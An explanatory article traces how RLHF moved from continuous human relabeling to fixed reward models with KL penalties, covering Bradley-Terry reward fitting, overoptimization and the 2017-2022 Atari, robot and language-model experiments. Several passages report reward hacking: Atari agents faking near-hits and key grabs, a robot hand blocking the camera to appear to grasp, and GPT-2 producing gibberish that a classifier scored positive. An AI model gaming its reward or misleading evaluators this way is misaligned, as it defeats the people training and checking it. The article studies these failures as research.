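# Why language-model RLHF moved from continuous relabeling to KL penalties against a pretrained policy

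## Two ways to train on a reward learned from people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgments of its behavior. It suits goals that people can recognize but nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as a clean backflip by a simulated robot or a good summary of a news story. People compare examples of the system's behavior, developers fit a model that predicts those comparisons, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the system to score well on that model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the method to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using Atari games and simulated robots. Researchers at OpenAI applied it to language models two years later, and it has since become a standard stage in building chatbots.

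Christiano and colleagues kept asking people for new labels while the agent trained, so the learned reward changed along with the agent. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) did the same in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. By 2022, developers of language models usually started from a model that could already write, trained it against a learned reward that stayed fixed, and subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty appeared in 2019, in a system where people still labeled throughout training. Developers dropped continuous labeling later, for reasons of engineering and label quality, so the dates only partly fit the idea that the penalty replaced it.

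### A score learned from comparisons

RLHF trains a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For an Atari agent, the situation is the last few screens and the action is a joystick move. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes language models in the same terms. The situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), which Meta's LLaMA picks from a vocabulary of 32,000. Many RLHF methods simplify this by treating the whole response as a single action with a single score, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026).

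Reinforcement learning needs a number, the reward, for how well the policy did. People cannot supply it directly because there is too much behavior to judge. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), the policy wrote two million responses while being trained to summarize, but people gave at most 60,000 labels. A reward model supplies the reward instead. It is a neural network that takes a piece of behavior and returns one number. For language tasks, developers usually build it from a copy of a pretrained language model, replacing the final layer with one that outputs a score. They train it on comparisons ("this one is better than that one") because people find it hard to give consistent scores on an absolute scale.

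To get from comparisons to scores, this work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, and the formula predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 raises that to 95%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. Developers fit the network by adjusting it until its gaps give the highest possible probability to the choices people actually made. If labelers pick A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap is about 1. In the Atari and robot experiments, the score of a clip was the sum of the predicted rewards at each step, but the formula was the same. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess,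 where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

Only the gap between the two scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%. Because comparisons alone don't determine the zero point, developers set it by convention, for instance by shifting all scores so that human-written examples average 0. A score of 8 therefore has no meaning on its own, and an unusually high score on an unfamiliar response is not by itself a sign of unusual quality.

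Training a policy with a reward model is a loop. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm compares that score with the score predicted for the prompt. The algorithm then makes the response more likely if it scored higher than predicted and less likely if it scored lower. Most language-model work has used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in a single update.

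### Why the score stops being reliable

A reward model generalizes from examples that cover only a small part of the possible responses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that their reward model had a small number of comparisons to learn from, drawn from a fairly narrow range of summaries. Training then moves the policy out of that range by design, since the aim is to produce responses that the starting policy seldom produced. This mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift.

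More labels of the same kind do not fix this problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why. Suppose people label responses from the starting policy, and the reward model can approximate human judgment but never match it exactly. Fitting then makes the approximation as good as possible on responses typical of the starting policy. Once the policy has changed, different reward model parameters would predict people's choices better on the new responses, but even unlimited labels on the old ones would not lead to those parameters. The argument depends on the reward model being only an approximation, which seems a safe assumption. In real projects, labels are also scarce. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute wrong scores on unfamiliar inputs to that scarcity, combined with a network that has to fill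 in everything between its examples.

Training moves the policy toward unfamiliar responses that score high, either because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyzes a mild version of this problem, in which the score equals true quality plus independent random noise. If quality and noise vary equally, a response that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better than average. A higher score still means higher quality on average. The results were worse in the paper's experiments with language models, where true quality rose at first and later fell while the reward model's score kept rising.

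Overoptimization is training past that turning point, where a higher reward-model score no longer means better behavior. Detecting it requires a gold reward, a separate measure of quality that the policy does not train on. Ibarz and colleagues used the Atari game's own score, and Stiennon and colleagues collected new human judgments. To avoid the expense of human judgments, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the gold reward and trained smaller reward models to imitate it.

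Developers can keep updating the reward model as the policy changes. People label the policy's latest behavior, so a trick that earned an undeserved score starts losing comparisons soon after it becomes common. Alternatively, developers can leave the reward model alone and penalize the policy for departing from a fixed reference policy, usually the model it started from, whose responses resemble the labeled ones. Relabeling doesn't restrict where the policy ends up, but it takes people's time during training. A penalty needs no new labels, but it holds back good departures along with bad ones, and it makes sense only if the reference policy is worth staying near, which a randomly initialized Atari agent is not. Developers can combine the two methods or use others. For example, Ackermann and colleagues keep the old labels and give more weight to comparisons between responses that the current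 policy favors.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

"Far" needs a definition, and language-model RLHF takes it from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a trained policy π and a reference policy ρ, it is

KL(π, ρ) = sum over all responses y of π(y) × log(π(y) / ρ(y))

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference policy, averaged over responses sampled from the trained policy.

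If the reference policy outputs "yes" to a yes-or-no question half the time, and the trained policy outputs it 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A policy that always outputs "yes" has a divergence of 0.69. If the reference policy had output "yes" only 1% of the time, training the policy to output it 90% of the time would give a divergence of 3.8, about ten times the first figure. The divergence therefore grows much more when training makes a rare answer common than when it removes an answer the reference policy often produced. This is useful because the reward model has the fewest labels for responses that were rare under the reference policy.

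Drawing several responses from the starting policy and keeping the one the reward model scores highest gives a sense of the scale of KL divergence. By the formula Gao and colleagues use, choosing the best of two gives a divergence of 0.19 nats from the starting policy, and choosing the best of a thousand gives about 6 nats. They caution against treating KL divergence as a measure of how much the behavior has changed in substance. A small, well-aimed change in probabilities can greatly alter what a policy does, and its quality can stay the same even after a large change.

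The KL penalty reduces the reward in proportion to this divergence. It is easy to confuse with PPO's limit on step size, which also involves a KL divergence. The penalty compares the policy with a fixed reference policy, while PPO's limit compares it with a recent version of itself and so still lets it change a lot over many updates.

### Two meanings of "online"

Papers on RLHF use "online" to mean either drawing fresh samples from the current policy or collecting fresh human labels on those samples. The standard language-model setup, PPO against a frozen reward model (one that isn't updated while the policy trains), is online only in the first sense. At every step, the policy generates new responses, and the reward model scores them instead of people.

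Papers disagree on whether that counts as online. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) says it does, treating the reward model's output as feedback from the environment, but acknowledges that there is no agreed definition and that some researchers call the same arrangement offline. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) classifies a method as offline even though it runs PPO, because its preference data never grows. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) reserves "online RLHF" for methods that collect new preference data in every round and update both the reward model and the policy. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) describes RLHF as an inherently online problem that has become an offline one because keeping people in the loop is costly.

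The older papers also use these terms inconsistently. Ziegler and colleagues use "online" for labels that people give throughout training and "offline" for labels on the original model's responses only. A year later, in 2020, Stiennon and colleagues called their own work "offline", although they alternated between collecting large batches of labels and retraining, and the batches included summaries from newer policies. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic describe an "iterated online" procedure that updated the reward model and the policy with new labels about once a week. Despite their opposite names, the 2020 and 2022 procedures differ mainly in how often they collected labels and retrained.

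The two methods differ in when people provide labels. In continuous relabeling, people judge the current policy's behavior, and developers retrain the reward model while the policy is still training. In batched labeling, developers collect a large set of labels, fit a reward model, and freeze it while they train a policy against it. They may then repeat the cycle. If they collect labels only once, every label is about the starting policy's behavior.

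### Five systems, 2017 to 2022

The table applies those descriptions to five systems. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the last one, InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. The KL penalty appears in 2019 alongside continuous relabeling, and the labeling schedule changes in 2020.

| Year | System | Starting policy | When people gave labels | KL penalty toward a reference policy |
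|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Atari and robot agents, Christiano and colleagues | Randomly initialized network | Throughout training, at a falling rate | No |
| 2018 | Atari agents, Ibarz and colleagues | Network pretrained to imitate human play | 500 labels at the start, 6,300 more during training (full schedule) | No; an extra loss term favored the human demonstrators' actions |
| 2019 | Text continuation and summarization, Ziegler and colleagues | Pretrained GPT-2 | Throughout training; in some runs, once, on the starting model's responses | Yes |
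| 2020 | Summarization, Stiennon and colleagues | GPT-3-style model after supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries | In large batches, alternating with retraining | Yes |
| 2022 | InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations | Before the final policy training; mostly on supervised policies' responses, some on PPO policies' | Yes |

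## Continuous relabeling in the Atari and robot experiments of 2017 and 2018

The papers on the first two systems in the table each include an experiment in which agents trained without new labels. In 2017 the researchers collected every label before training began, and in 2018 they froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. In some games the agents earned high predicted reward while playing badly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, cites both experiments to argue for giving feedback during training.

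### The 2017 training loop

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts in an Atari game or a physics simulator. The reward model scores every step, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more of that reward.
2. The system picks pairs of short clips from the agent's behavior and shows them to a person, who chooses the better one.
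3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and its updated parameters go back to the first process.

Agent training, labeling and reward-model training run asynchronously. The agent therefore trains on a reward model that does not yet reflect the most recent labels, and those labels judge behavior from a slightly earlier version of the agent.

The clips lasted 1.7 seconds in Atari and 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks. With shorter clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. They could answer "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the system discarded "can't tell" answers. The written instructions told contractors to judge only what they saw happen. In Pong, knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle was good and letting it past the agent's own paddle was bad, regardless of how the agent got into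 that position.

The fitting procedure allows for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance of a preference never goes above 95%, however large the gap in reward. The system also fixes the reward's scale and zero point by normalizing the reward model's output to an average of zero and a constant standard deviation (1 for robots, 0.05 for Atari). Without this, the strength of the training signal could jump whenever the reward model changed.

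The researchers also removed other clues about the goal. They blacked out the on-screen score and didn't tell the agent when a game ended, because the end of a game is a hint that something went wrong. Human feedback was then the agent's only guidance, so no other signal could make up for a bad reward model.

Labeling started before the agent did any learning. In Atari, people first compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained network, and the reward model made 200 passes over those labels. The aim was to keep the agent from learning a bad policy, perhaps irreversibly, from a reward model that knew nothing. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all labels came from the untrained network. After that the labeling rate fell. In Atari it was roughly proportional to

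5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

where T is the number of frames so far. The rate is down to half its initial level at 5 million frames and to a tenth at 45 million. Christiano and colleagues describe this as a compromise: the reward model has to be decent from the start, but it also has to adapt as the agent reaches new situations. The schedule was only approximate when people did the labeling, since contractors worked at uneven rates.

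The Atari reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would carry enough weight once the total grew large. A full run with human feedback used 5,500 labels, so by the end the oldest 2,500 were no longer in use, including all 500 for the untrained network's behavior. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues kept every label and sampled from all of them equally. Neither paper compares the two approaches.

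With continuous relabeling and 700 human labels per task, the robot agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Atari was harder. Some agents matched ordinary reinforcement learning, but the one playing Q*bert never got past the first level with human labels.

### Why labels on a beginner go stale

The agent "starts by acting randomly", according to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). An untrained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move to the right, twitches and falls. Comparing clips of these falls can teach the reward model that falling to the right is better than falling to the left, but no clip shows a hop. Once the robot can hop, the reward model has to score hops after training only on labels about falls.

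Those early labels have stopped being relevant because the agent no longer spends its time in the situations they describe. They are still correct, since a person who preferred one fall to another would presumably do so again.

In some games the early labels contain little information. Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye award points so rarely that neither clip in a typical pair includes any, and the comparison ends in a tie. Ibarz and colleagues found a high share of ties in both games. They also pointed out that when an agent explores poorly, its clips all look alike, so it learns little from people's comparisons and keeps exploring poorly. They addressed this by starting from human demonstrations.

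### Collecting every label at the start

Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, removing parts of their method one at a time to find out which mattered. In one ablation, they gathered all the labels at the beginning of training. The robot agents had 700 labels, as in the other ablations, and the Atari agents had 5,000 instead of the usual 5,500. A program generated these synthetic labels by comparing clips using the task's true reward. The robot results are averages of five runs, and the Atari results are averages of three.

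Agents trained this way did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so volleys ran extremely long and repeated the same sequence of shots. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the change in the agent's behavior during training, which meant that the reward model captured only part of the true reward. Maximizing that part produced bizarre play. They conclude that feedback must be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

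The Pong result makes sense given what the labels covered. An untrained agent misses most balls, so clips of its play show many lost points and few won ones. A reward model trained on those clips could learn that losing a point is bad without learning that winning one is good. Such a model would rate an endless volley as perfect play, because the agent never loses a point.

Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the same work, give a somewhat different explanation. If feedback stops early, they write, the agent keeps exploring, and the reward model must estimate rewards in situations on which nobody has given feedback. Some estimates are too high, and the agent learns whatever behavior earns them. In this explanation the reward model overestimates the reward for volleys, whereas in the other it only lacks information about winning points.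 The published results don't distinguish between the two explanations, and both may have contributed.

The experiment is good evidence that labels on an untrained agent are not enough. The labels covered plenty of footage, nearly five hours in 5,000 pairs of 1.7-second clips, but all of it showed a network that couldn't play. The ablation did not test whether labels collected once on a competent agent would also fail, so the conclusion that feedback "in general" has to accompany learning goes further than the result.

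### A finished reward model and a new agent

The 2018 experiment comes closer to that question, because its reward models had been trained on skilled play. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games in 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each, so continuous relabeling at this scale was a long series of very short batches. The reward model stayed fixed within a round. After each round, an annotator compared randomly chosen clips from it, and the reward model was trained on the enlarged set of labels.

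For each game, the researchers froze the reward model from their most successful run with the full schedule of 6,800 labels and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any of the nine games, even though its reward was informative from the first step, while the original had to learn from a reward model that was still being trained.

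In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply during training while the game score collapsed. For comparison, agents trained with live synthetic labels, demonstrations and extra labels generated from those demonstrations averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye.

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of systems that satisfied their stated objective without achieving its purpose, includes all three cases and credits them to Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2018 paper. The Hero agent fired shots that seemed about to hit a spider but barely missed. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent moved as if to grab a key but never took it. The agent in Private Eye did something similar when capturing a suspect.

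All three tricks exploit the same weakness. People, or the program standing in for them, judge a clip as a whole, so the label doesn't show which moment was good. Suppose grabbing the key is worth 1, and the reward model gives 0.5 for reaching toward it and 0.5 for taking it. If every reach in the labeled clips ends in a grab, the total for each clip is right, and no comparison reveals the mistake. An agent that reaches and pulls back ten times then collects 5, while an agent that takes the key collects 1. Ibarz and colleagues found this pattern in their reward models. Predicted rewards matched true rewards better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and they link the weaker match over short intervals to the games where an agent can exploit badly timed rewards.

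Because the labels were synthetic, human error can't explain the collapse. But the experiment used only one reward model per game, and the published training curves show a single run for each of the three failures. Six of the nine games had no such collapse, so freezing the reward model does not always cause one.

The reward models were also small. Each had four convolutional layers with 16 filters, followed by a layer of 64 units, and learned its visual features from a few thousand pairs of clips. Its only information about spiders or keys came from the labels on those pairs. Reusing layers from a network trained on photographs helped only slightly in a few games. The experiment can't show how often a reward model built from a large pretrained language model would have similar gaps.

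### Did the new agent have demonstrations?

The standard agent in the 2018 paper trained on human demonstrations before entering the game and kept them in its memory permanently. An extra term in its training objective favored the human's action over the alternatives in every demonstrated situation. If the new agents also had this term, then continual training toward human play did not stop them from exploiting the reward model. Otherwise, the experiment did not test whether such training would have helped.

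The paper leaves this open. Its main text describes training a new agent "from scratch", which suggests no pretraining, but its appendix describes demonstrations as part of the standard agent and lists no separate settings for the frozen-reward runs.

Some indirect evidence makes it more likely that the new agents had demonstrations. Their scores fell, so they must have been scoring earlier in training, and agents with live labels but no demonstrations made no progress at all in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. However, a finished reward model might guide an untrained agent to its first points when an unfinished one would not.

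Demonstrations, when present, restrained the agent only in situations the human player had recorded, because the extra term did not apply elsewhere. They did influence the policy there. A conference reviewer of the paper by Ibarz and colleagues worried that permanent demonstrations would pull the policy in the wrong direction whenever the human had played badly. In Enduro, where the human player was relatively weak, demonstrations did lower the agent's score.

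### Freezing the reward or starting over

The 2018 test stopped the labels and replaced an experienced agent with a new one at the same time. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked more closely at the change of agent. They repeatedly trained an agent and a reward model together, froze the reward model, and trained randomly initialized agents on it.

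Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labeling, from 1 million steps in total to 8 million, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they used ten reward models and trained five new agents on each. With more training, the original agents ran better but the new agents ran worse.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the labeled clips caused this. An agent that improves a lot between rounds soon produces only good running, so nearly all the labeled clips in the 8-million-step run they examined showed high reward. Few covered the transition from flailing to running, where a new agent has to begin. The 1-million-step run had clips from the whole range. The effect did not appear in their simpler test environments, and they caution that the Atari failures may have had a different cause.

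If the explanation is right, relabeling can make a reward model more accurate for the current agent and less useful for any other. The 3,000-label buffer of 2017 would have made the model even less useful for a new agent, because it deleted every label on the original agent's early behavior. The 2018 system kept its early labels, but those came from an agent that had already trained on demonstrations. A new agent without that training would have started in situations that the labels hardly covered.

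McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward model can't train a new agent shouldn't count as learning a reward function. They would call it a way of learning a policy, with the reward model as an aid. This limitation doesn't matter to someone who only wants a good Atari player, because the original agent already plays well and they can discard the reward model. But it matters a great deal to a developer who plans to train a new policy on a stored reward model.

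New agents don't always fail. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a similar test, using rewards corrected with feedback. New policies reached near-optimal performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward. They advise training a new policy for the same number of steps and then stopping.

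### How live labels close a loophole

While labeling continues, clips of the Hero agent narrowly missing the spider start losing comparisons to clips in which the spider dies, and the retrained reward model scores the near misses lower.

The 2018 agent then unlearned the habit with the help of its memory, which stored what it saw and did over its last million steps, but not the rewards. Each time the agent reused an old experience, the system recomputed the reward with the latest reward model, so a near miss from several rounds earlier lost its value too. Ibarz and colleagues compare the process to adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that fool a model and add them to its training data. Here the agent finds those inputs as a side effect of seeking reward.

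Relabeling corrects an error in the learned reward only after the agent has started exploiting it. Ibarz and colleagues observed that even when labels were collected throughout training, game scores sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

The labeling schedule works out to roughly 50 comparisons per round at the start of training and 5 at the end. Five comparisons show ten clips out of a round that contains 4,000. A trick that takes up 1% of the agent's play has about a 10% chance of appearing in at least one of those ten clips, while a trick that takes up half is almost certain to appear. Late in training, a trick may therefore have to become common before anyone can mark it down. Human annotators added a further delay, because they labeled only about once every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps.

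Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback, and they concluded that live feedback effectively prevents it in Atari. Most of their runs used synthetic labels, though, which arrive immediately after each round and contain no mistakes unless the researchers add them. Another reviewer called this reliance the paper's largest problem. The human annotators made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons. Errors at that rate did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

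Annotators also taught the wrong goals, and live labeling did not correct this. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized dying, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. The paper attributes these cases to a difference between the annotator's goal and the game's rather than to exploitation of the reward model, though the two problems look much the same in the game score.

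Continuous relabeling can correct a reward model that disagrees with people, but it can't correct mistakes in the people's own judgments. OpenAI described an example from the 2017 work. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the camera and the object instead, so it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators were watching the current policy, as the method requires, and they approved. More labels from the same camera would have reinforced this behavior. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

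### What limited the policy

The 2017 and 2018 agents had some limits on how they could change. The robot agents used Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO. Like PPO's limit on step size, TRPO's trust region is centered on the latest policy and moves with it.

The 2017 agents also received an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping their choice of action unpredictable. Christiano and colleagues expected the reward function to keep changing and wanted the agents to keep exploring so they could adapt. This purpose was almost the opposite of a KL penalty's. The entropy bonus was the only TRPO setting they adjusted.

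The two are close relatives mathematically. For an Atari agent with N possible moves,

entropy = log N − KL(policy, uniform)

where "uniform" is a policy that picks every move equally often. Rewarding entropy is therefore the same as penalizing divergence from random button-pressing. This does tie the agent to something fixed, but not to anything worth staying near.

The 2018 agents learned to estimate the value of each action and usually took the one with the highest estimate, moving at random 10% of the time at first and 1% later. They had no trust region or entropy bonus, and only the demonstrations kept them near the policy they started with.

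## What a strong starting policy changes

Demonstrations also gave the 2018 agents a better start than the 2017 agents had. Ibarz and colleagues measured the benefit by training agents with and without demonstrations on nine games. The agents trained with demonstrations started with more knowledge than the untrained agents of 2017, but less than the language models of 2019, which had learned from a vast amount of human writing before anyone labeled their output.

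### Demonstrations in nine Atari games

An expert game tester played three to nine episodes of each game. The researchers compared agents that learned from demonstrations alone, preferences alone, or both, with budgets of about 1,100 to 6,800 labels.

Agents trained on preferences alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Hero, extra preference labels helped only agents that also had demonstrations. In Q*bert, agents with demonstrations and 1,100 labels outscored agents with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Demonstrations made no clear difference in most of the other games.

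Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. At the paper's rate of 750 labels an hour, 6,800 labels take about nine hours, while the demonstrations for Montezuma's Revenge amount to about 20 minutes of play. A demonstration shows the agent which button to press at every moment, while a comparison indicates only which of two clips is better. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, was enough to improve scores significantly.

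Demonstrations lowered scores in Enduro, where the human player averaged 641 points. Agents trained on preferences alone reached about 1,600, but agents that also had demonstrations reached only about 1,200, even with extra labels generated from those demonstrations. When the researchers gradually removed the term that favored the human's actions, scores rose in Enduro and fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those two games, the agents needed that term throughout training as well as a good start.

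These comparisons show that a good start helps an agent find rewarding behavior. They provide little evidence about whether it stops an agent from exploiting a reward model, because every agent trained on preferences kept receiving new labels, which could correct exploitation. The frozen-reward experiment removed the new labels, but it had no matched groups with and without demonstrations. The Private Eye results suggest that an agent can lose a good start. Agents that only imitated the human outscored agents that went on to train on preferences, unless the researchers added automatic labels that ranked the demonstrations above the agent's own play.

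### What pretraining supplies

The first labels in the 2017 Atari experiments were comparisons between clips of random play. Ziegler and colleagues began with GPT-2, already trained to predict web text. They showed people an excerpt from a book with four possible continuations and asked, for example, which was the most positive and happy. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. In GPT-2's continuation, one of them asks to speak to an officer, while in the trained policy's, the constable stands up and smiles, obviously pleased to see them. Both continuations are readable English, so even the earliest labels could reflect the quality the researchers wanted to teach.

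GPT-2 already wrote cheerful continuations some of the time, so training only had to make them more common. The 2017 agents had to find good behavior first. Christiano and colleagues note that Enduro was hard to learn even from the game's own score, because an agent making random moves rarely passes another car.

The reward model also benefited from pretraining. Ziegler and colleagues built it from GPT-2 because it "needs to understand language". For the two writing-style tasks, 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 20,000, and people preferred the trained policy's continuations to GPT-2's between 86% and 88% of the time. The Atari reward models of 2017 had about as many labels but also had to learn from them what a ball or a car looks like. Even with pretraining, some tasks took more labels, and the summarization experiments used up to 60,000.

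Ziegler and colleagues started the policy and the reward model as copies of GPT-2 and trained them separately, because they could not get one shared network to do both jobs. They had hoped that sharing would keep the reward model strong enough to resist exploitation. But the policy trained on far more responses than people had labeled, and repeating the labels often enough to keep up led to overfitting. Ibarz and colleagues also tried sharing layers between the two networks, and copying layers from one to the other, but both made training unstable.

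### A response gets one score

An Atari reward model scores every step of a game that, from the agent's point of view, never ends, while a reward model for text usually scores a complete response once. In the 2019 experiments, a response was a continuation of 24 tokens or a summary of up to 75, short enough for a person to read in full, so the label and the score both applied to the whole response. The tricks in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge depended on errors in the timing of rewards within a clip. A single score for the whole response can't contain that kind of error, though the reward model can still overrate the response as a whole.

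People's choices are also easier to interpret with a language model, because it can answer the same prompt many times and people can compare those answers directly. Christiano and colleagues could not return a game to a chosen moment, so the two clips in a pair generally began in different situations.

In a game, an agent has to learn by acting which rules determine what happens next. When a language model writes a single response, the "environment" only adds each chosen token to the text so far. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as close to a contextual bandit, a problem in which a system sees a situation, makes one choice and receives one reward. The prompts come from a fixed dataset, so training changes only the responses, whereas an Atari agent also sees different parts of the game as it improves.

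This simplification suits single answers and short summaries. A long conversation brings back some of the difficulties of a long game. The user's replies depend on what the model has written, and Clay and colleagues estimate that optimizing a whole conversation could involve more than 10,000 token choices.

### Why a random policy makes a poor reference

A language model gives sensible text a far higher probability than gibberish. A penalty for departing from the model is therefore small when a policy switches between two ordinary sentences and large when it writes nonsense.

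An untrained Atari agent gives its moves nearly equal probabilities. With the 18 possible moves Ibarz and colleagues used, a policy that always makes the right move diverges from random play by log 18, or 2.9 nats per step, and so does a policy that always makes the wrong one. A KL penalty would therefore be the same for both, and it would discourage the agent from committing to any move, which it has to do to play well.

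The imitation-trained agents of 2018 played better, but they nearly always took the move with the highest estimated value. A KL penalty toward such a policy would be large for almost every other move, even those nearly as good.

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive continuations, using a classifier of product reviews as the reward. In one test, they replaced the KL penalty toward GPT-2 with an entropy bonus, which in effect makes random tokens the reference. The resulting policy wrote gibberish such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". A policy trained with neither a penalty nor a bonus also wrote gibberish, and the classifier rated the output of both policies about 99.97% positive on average. Both had started from GPT-2, so a strong starting policy did not by itself prevent exploitation of the reward.

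### From a raw model to a supervised one

In their 2019 work on summarization, Ziegler and colleagues started from GPT-2 without further training. They put "TL;DR:" after a Reddit post or news article and let the model continue. Its summaries were fluent, but when the researchers checked 30 from each source, they found only 6 accurate.

They also tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human-written summaries before reinforcement learning. The two starting points led to very different policies after training with 60,000 labels:

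| | Raw GPT-2, then RL | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences copied, Reddit posts | 71% | 6% |
| Whole sentences copied, news articles | 98% | 30% |
| Accurate summaries, Reddit posts | 26 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Accurate summaries, news articles | 29 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Labelers' preference, Reddit posts | 80% | 20% |
| Labelers' preference, news articles | 74% | 26% |

With the supervised start, the model wrote summaries in its own words, but many contained errors, such as swapped names. Labelers preferred copied summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers used copying as a quick test of accuracy, since labelers also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Human ratings therefore did not favor SFT, although the SFT policies scored higher on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with human-written summaries.

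Stiennon and colleagues nevertheless started from SFT in 2020, using about 123,000 filtered Reddit posts and the posters' own summaries, with 5% held out for testing. Before any reinforcement learning, labelers preferred a large SFT model's summaries to the human-written ones 43% of the time. The SFT model wrote the initial summaries for people to compare, and both the policy and the reward model started from it. It was also the reference policy for the KL penalty, so the early comparisons covered the kind of text that the penalty favored.

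The researchers also kept the value function, the network that predicts scores for PPO, entirely separate from the policy, because training a shared network could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining.

InstructGPT followed the same order in 2022. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* describes SFT, then reward modeling, then reinforcement learning as the standard procedure.

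### When labels on the starting policy are enough

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical condition under which a fixed set of labels is enough. The condition is about coverage, or how well the labeled responses represent the ones the trained policy will write.

Suppose people label responses from the reference policy, and training makes no response more than C times as likely as it was. Each response's error then gets at most C times its previous weight in the average, so the reward model's average squared error on the new policy's responses is at most C times its average on the reference policy's responses. If the reward model is accurate on the reference policy's responses, it stays fairly accurate on the new policy's when C is 4, but that accuracy guarantees almost nothing when C is a billion.

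A small C for every conceivable policy would require the reference policy to produce every possible response fairly often, which no language model does. Song and colleagues need it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. The penalty keeps the trained policy inside that region, as a short argument shows. The policy could have stayed identical to the reference policy and paid no penalty. If training finds the best policy for its objective, any departure must have gained at least as much reward as it cost. When scores lie between −R and R, the gain is at most 2R, so

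β × KL(trained policy, reference policy) ≤ 2R

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by β gives the largest possible divergence. A fixed set of labels is therefore enough if the reward model is accurate on the reference policy's responses and C is small for every policy within that divergence.

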